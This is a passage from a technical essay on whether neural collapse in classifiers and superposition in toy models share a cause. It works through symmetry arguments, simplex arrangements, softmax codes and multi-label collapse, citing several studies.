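| Loss | Cross-entropy or squared error on the label | Squared error on every feature value |
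| Centring | The simplex appears after subtracting the global mean | None |
| What is lost | Differences within a class | Some combinations of active features |
| Shape | One simplex | Many small blocks, some of them simplices |

Liu and colleagues list neural collapse among the settings in which ETFs minimise interference, which suggests that it shares a purpose with superposition. Ivanitskiy and colleagues regard the two phenomena as distinct. Neither paper tests whether they share a cause, but the mathematical models of the two phenomena differ in what training can adjust. In the unconstrained features model of neural collapse, training can adjust each picture's feature vector independently, whereas in the toy model of superposition, changing one feature's direction changes the stored vector of every input that contains the feature.

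The answer also depends on how superposition is defined. Shi and colleagues say features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover each one accurately enough. If we treat each class as a feature, a collapsed classifier can meet this condition even when n is smaller than d. But Shi and colleagues measure the degree of superposition by the number of recovered features per dimension, which is only 0.02 for ten classes in 512 dimensions.

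Centring weakens the resemblance further. If the class means are orthogonal before centring, as Nam and colleagues describe them, they do not interfere. The class weight vectors match the toy model more closely, because cross-entropy itself removes their shared component.

Both networks can end up discarding the direction (1, 1, …, 1). This does not increase a classifier's cross-entropy loss, but a toy model that discards this direction cannot represent an input in which all features are equally active.

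### The argument from symmetry

The case for a common cause starts with a symmetry that both losses share. Renaming equally common classes doesn't change the classifier's loss, and the same is true of equally important and equally frequent features in the toy model. Both losses also penalise large positive overlaps.

Suppose the solution is as symmetric as the loss, so that no permutation of the items changes the Gram matrix. Some permutation carries any item to any other, so all the diagonal entries are equal. Some permutation also carries any pair of items to any other pair, so all the off-diagonal entries are equal. The Gram matrix is therefore

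G = aI + bJ,

where J is the all-ones matrix. Its eigenvalue is a + nb in the direction (1, 1, …, 1) and a in the n − 1 directions orthogonal to that. The squared distance between any two of the vectors is 2a, so a is positive if the vectors are distinct. The rank is then n − 1 or n, which requires n ≤ d + 1.

If the rank is n − 1, then b = −a/n and the vectors form a simplex ETF. If the rank is n, the vectors are linearly independent and all meet at the same angle, which is a right angle when b = 0. Whatever the value of b, subtracting their mean leaves a simplex. The simplex of centred class means therefore follows from symmetry alone, provided that the means are distinct, so it is weak evidence of which loss produced it.

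Ivanov and colleagues apply the same reasoning to parts of an arrangement. In their example, a network stores "rock", "paper" and "scissors" as a triangle in one plane, and "heads" and "tails" as an antipodal pair perpendicular to that plane. The triangle's Gram matrix is (3/2)I − (1/2)J, and permuting its three vectors doesn't change it. Swapping "rock" with "heads" would change the Gram matrix of the whole set.

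### When the solution is less symmetric than the loss

The weak step is the assumption that a symmetric loss has a symmetric solution. Four equally important features in the plane can form two antipodal pairs, and there are three ways to pair them. Permuting the features turns one pairing into another, so all three have the same loss, but none of their Gram matrices is unchanged by every permutation. The average of the three matrices is unchanged by every permutation. It has 1 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere, which is the Gram matrix of a regular tetrahedron. Because that matrix has rank 3, no four vectors in the plane have this Gram matrix.

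For a balanced classifier with enough dimensions, averaging gives a symmetric optimum. Zhu and colleagues used a convex problem for cross-entropy with weight decay, in which the variable is the matrix of scores. With one picture per class, renaming the classes turns one optimal matrix into another, and by convexity the average of all these matrices is also optimal. The average has the form aI + bJ, where I is the identity and J is the all-ones matrix. Cross-entropy does not depend on b, and the penalty is smallest when b = −a/n, where n is the number of classes. The resulting matrix has rank n − 1, so d-dimensional features can produce it whenever n ≤ d + 1.

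The toy model meets neither condition. It has too few dimensions to represent most averages of Gram matrices, and its loss is not convex in the Gram matrix, because the error on an active feature stops growing once the ReLU outputs zero for it.

In narrow networks, the symmetry breaks more drastically. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained toy models on 10,000 equally frequent and important features, with 50 active on average. Although nothing in the data distinguishes the features, they split into two groups, one with vectors of nearly equal length and the other with vectors close to zero.

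These networks always stored more features than they had dimensions, but they stored all of them only above a critical width, which grows roughly as k log(n/k) when k features are active on average. Guo and colleagues explain this by comparing the loss from leaving a feature out, which is the same at any width, with the error from storing it, which shrinks as the network gets wider. By contrast, a balanced classifier with n ≤ d + 1 keeps either all its classes or none at its optimum. It keeps none when weight decay is too strong, which makes all its weights and features zero.

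Classifiers also break the symmetry when a simplex no longer fits. Alcala and colleagues found that the best softmax code for six classes in four dimensions at low temperature is a tetrahedron and an antipodal pair. The four classes in the tetrahedron each have three neighbours at an overlap of −1/3, while the other two each have one neighbour at −1. So symmetry explains the simplex when it fits, but neither neural collapse nor superposition follows from symmetry in general.

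### Competition and thresholds

Even where a simplex fits, the two losses can rank arrangements differently. The table compares arrangements of four items in three dimensions, each represented by a vector of length 1. The classifier's features equal its weights. The smallest logit gap is the smallest difference between the correct score, or logit, and a wrong one. The cross-entropy column uses a temperature of 0.2, and the last column gives the toy model's error with zero biases and one active feature.

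| Arrangement | Smallest logit gap | Cross-entropy | Toy model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4/3 | 0.0038 | 0 |
| Triangle and one orthogonal vector | 1 | 0.0109 | 0 |
| Antipodal pair and two orthogonal vectors | 1 | 0.0167 | 0 |

Softmax depends on the differences between scores, so lowering a wrong score from 0 to −1/3 still reduces the loss, whereas the toy model's ReLU gives the same output for both. A lemma by Alcala and colleagues implies that the simplex is the best arrangement for the classifier at every temperature if n ≤ d + 1 and the features equal the weights. In the toy model, only inputs with several active features break the tie between the two scores, and they do not always favour the tetrahedron.

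Competition may also affect which items get a nonzero vector. In a toy model, a feature with a zero vector causes no interference. In a classifier without biases, a class with a zero weight vector always scores 0, and a nonzero vector that overlaps negatively with other classes would lower that score. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why language models represent even unimportant tokens without any special training rule, though they did not test it.

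### Toy models with one active feature

If the number of active items were the main difference, a toy model whose features exclude each other should behave like a classifier. Chen and colleagues' formula for inputs with one active feature of varying strength can be used to test this. The loss is zero exactly when all vectors have length 1, all biases are zero and no overlap is positive. For n between d + 2 and 2d, the sets of vectors that meet these conditions are exactly the softmax codes, so this toy model has the same solutions as the classifier's low-temperature problem, although one uses squared error and the other cross-entropy.

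The agreement may not extend to larger n. In the plane, the softmax code is a regular polygon for any number of classes. But Chen and colleagues conjecture that with more than eight features, the regular polygon that includes all of them is a critical point of the toy model's loss only if their number is a multiple of 4.

For n ≤ d + 1, the toy model still does not single out the simplex, but changing the data can make it do so. The argument here is a direct calculation, not a published experiment. Suppose that exactly one feature is active and that its value is always 1. The readout is perfect if bᵢ = 1 − ‖wᵢ‖² and

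‖wᵢ‖² − ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ ≥ 1 for all j ≠ i.

The left-hand side is the logit gap between classes i and j in a classifier whose features equal its weights. Adding up all n(n − 1) conditions gives

n Σ‖wᵢ‖² − ‖Σwᵢ‖² ≥ n(n − 1),

so the squared lengths add up to at least n − 1. Equality requires the vectors to sum to zero and every gap to be exactly 1, which makes the Gram matrix I − J/n. The solution with the smallest weights is therefore a simplex, with every bias equal to 1/n. This is also the solution that Mixon and colleagues found for classifiers trained with squared error.

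Weak weight decay would then favour the simplex even when d ≥ n and the vectors could be orthogonal, because the simplex's squared lengths add up to n − 1 and those of an orthonormal set add up to n. So in this version of the toy model, a shortage of dimensions does not cause the negative overlaps.

The preference disappears if some inputs are empty. A positive bias would produce a false signal on an empty input, so a perfect readout needs biases of zero or less. Every vector must then have length at least 1, and every set of unit vectors without positive overlaps reaches the new minimum of n. Empty inputs can be the most common kind in sparse toy data, but image classifiers have no equivalent because every picture belongs to a class.

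### Training examples as features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, obtained mutually exclusive items in another way, by training the ordinary toy model on a limited set of examples. Each example had 10,000 features, about ten of them active, and was rescaled to length 1. Most of the networks they visualised had two dimensions.

With small training sets, the directions of the individual features looked disordered, but the stored vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network was storing whole examples as if they were features, and only one example can be present at a time. With several thousand examples or more, the polygon disappeared and five of the features formed a pentagon. Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment and saw the same change, though it required a larger training set.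 He also found that networks with two dimensions began to store features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set.

The previous calculation explains why a polygon works for any number of examples. If the examples share no active features and the stored vectors have length ℓ, the readout is perfect when

ℓ²(1 − α) ≥ 1,

where α is the cosine of the angle between neighbouring corners. The factor 1 − α is the classifier's margin. Five examples need a length of 1.2 and a hundred need 22.5, so the number is limited only by numerical precision and by weight decay. This is the best evidence that the two phenomena are related. The network and the loss are those of superposition, but when only one item is present at a time, training spreads the items out as a classifier does.

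### Pictures with several labels

A classifier can also have several active items, as when a picture has both "bird" and "cat" as correct labels. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss*. The pick-all-label loss sums the ordinary cross-entropy for each correct label.

They analysed this loss with the unconstrained features model and weight decay, assuming that n ≤ d + 1 and that all label sets of the same size have equally many pictures. Sets of different sizes can be more or less common. At every optimum, the class weight vectors form a simplex, and a picture with label set S has the feature vector

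h = C Σ wᵢ, summed over the labels i in S,

where C depends only on the number of labels.

Four network architectures followed this pattern on artificial multi-label versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, as did ResNets on real photographs of house numbers. Li and colleagues measured the angle between the mean of each two-label class and the sum of the two single-label means, then divided it by the average angle over all combinations. This ratio fell towards zero during training, as did the usual measures of collapse. The pattern held when some two-label classes had fewer images than others, and even when one was missing from the training set.

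Apart from the factor C, the formula for h is the toy model's Wx, with a 1 in x for each label that is present. If the weight vectors have length 1 and C = 1, a picture with k labels has a score of (n − k)/(n − 1) for each correct label and −k/(n − 1) for every other label. With three classes and two labels, the scores are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, the same as for two active features in the toy model's triangle. For any k below n, only the correct labels have positive scores, so the signs identify them.

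Having several active items therefore does not by itself make the simplex suboptimal. The simplex remains optimal with this loss, whereas in the toy model with two active features of varying strength, one antipodal pair can have a lower error than the full simplex. The toy model has to reproduce each feature's strength, but the classifier only has to rank the correct labels above the others. The classifier's earlier layers can also use a different C for each number of labels, which the toy model's linear encoding cannot do. The theorem does not cover several labels with n > d + 1, the case that would most resemble superposition.

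### When the items are not interchangeable

Unequal relations between items distort the regular shapes in both neural collapse and superposition, as expected if symmetry produces them. Trained classifiers cluster related classes, and next-token predictors cluster related words. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) associates the simplex with tasks whose main goal is to separate balanced classes. It argues that the structure of the task governs the geometry in modular arithmetic, where the possible answers form a cycle.

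*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports a similar effect in superposition. In its experiments, autoencoders compress lists of the words in passages of internet text. The autoencoders place words that tend to occur together near each other, in arrangements that include clusters of related words and circles like those in language models. These structures are most prominent when the autoencoder has few dimensions or strong weight decay.

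This result also limits the claim that both losses penalise overlap. If two words often occur together, a positive overlap raises the readout of one when the other is present, which is often correct. An ordinary classifier gets no such benefit, because each picture has only one correct class.
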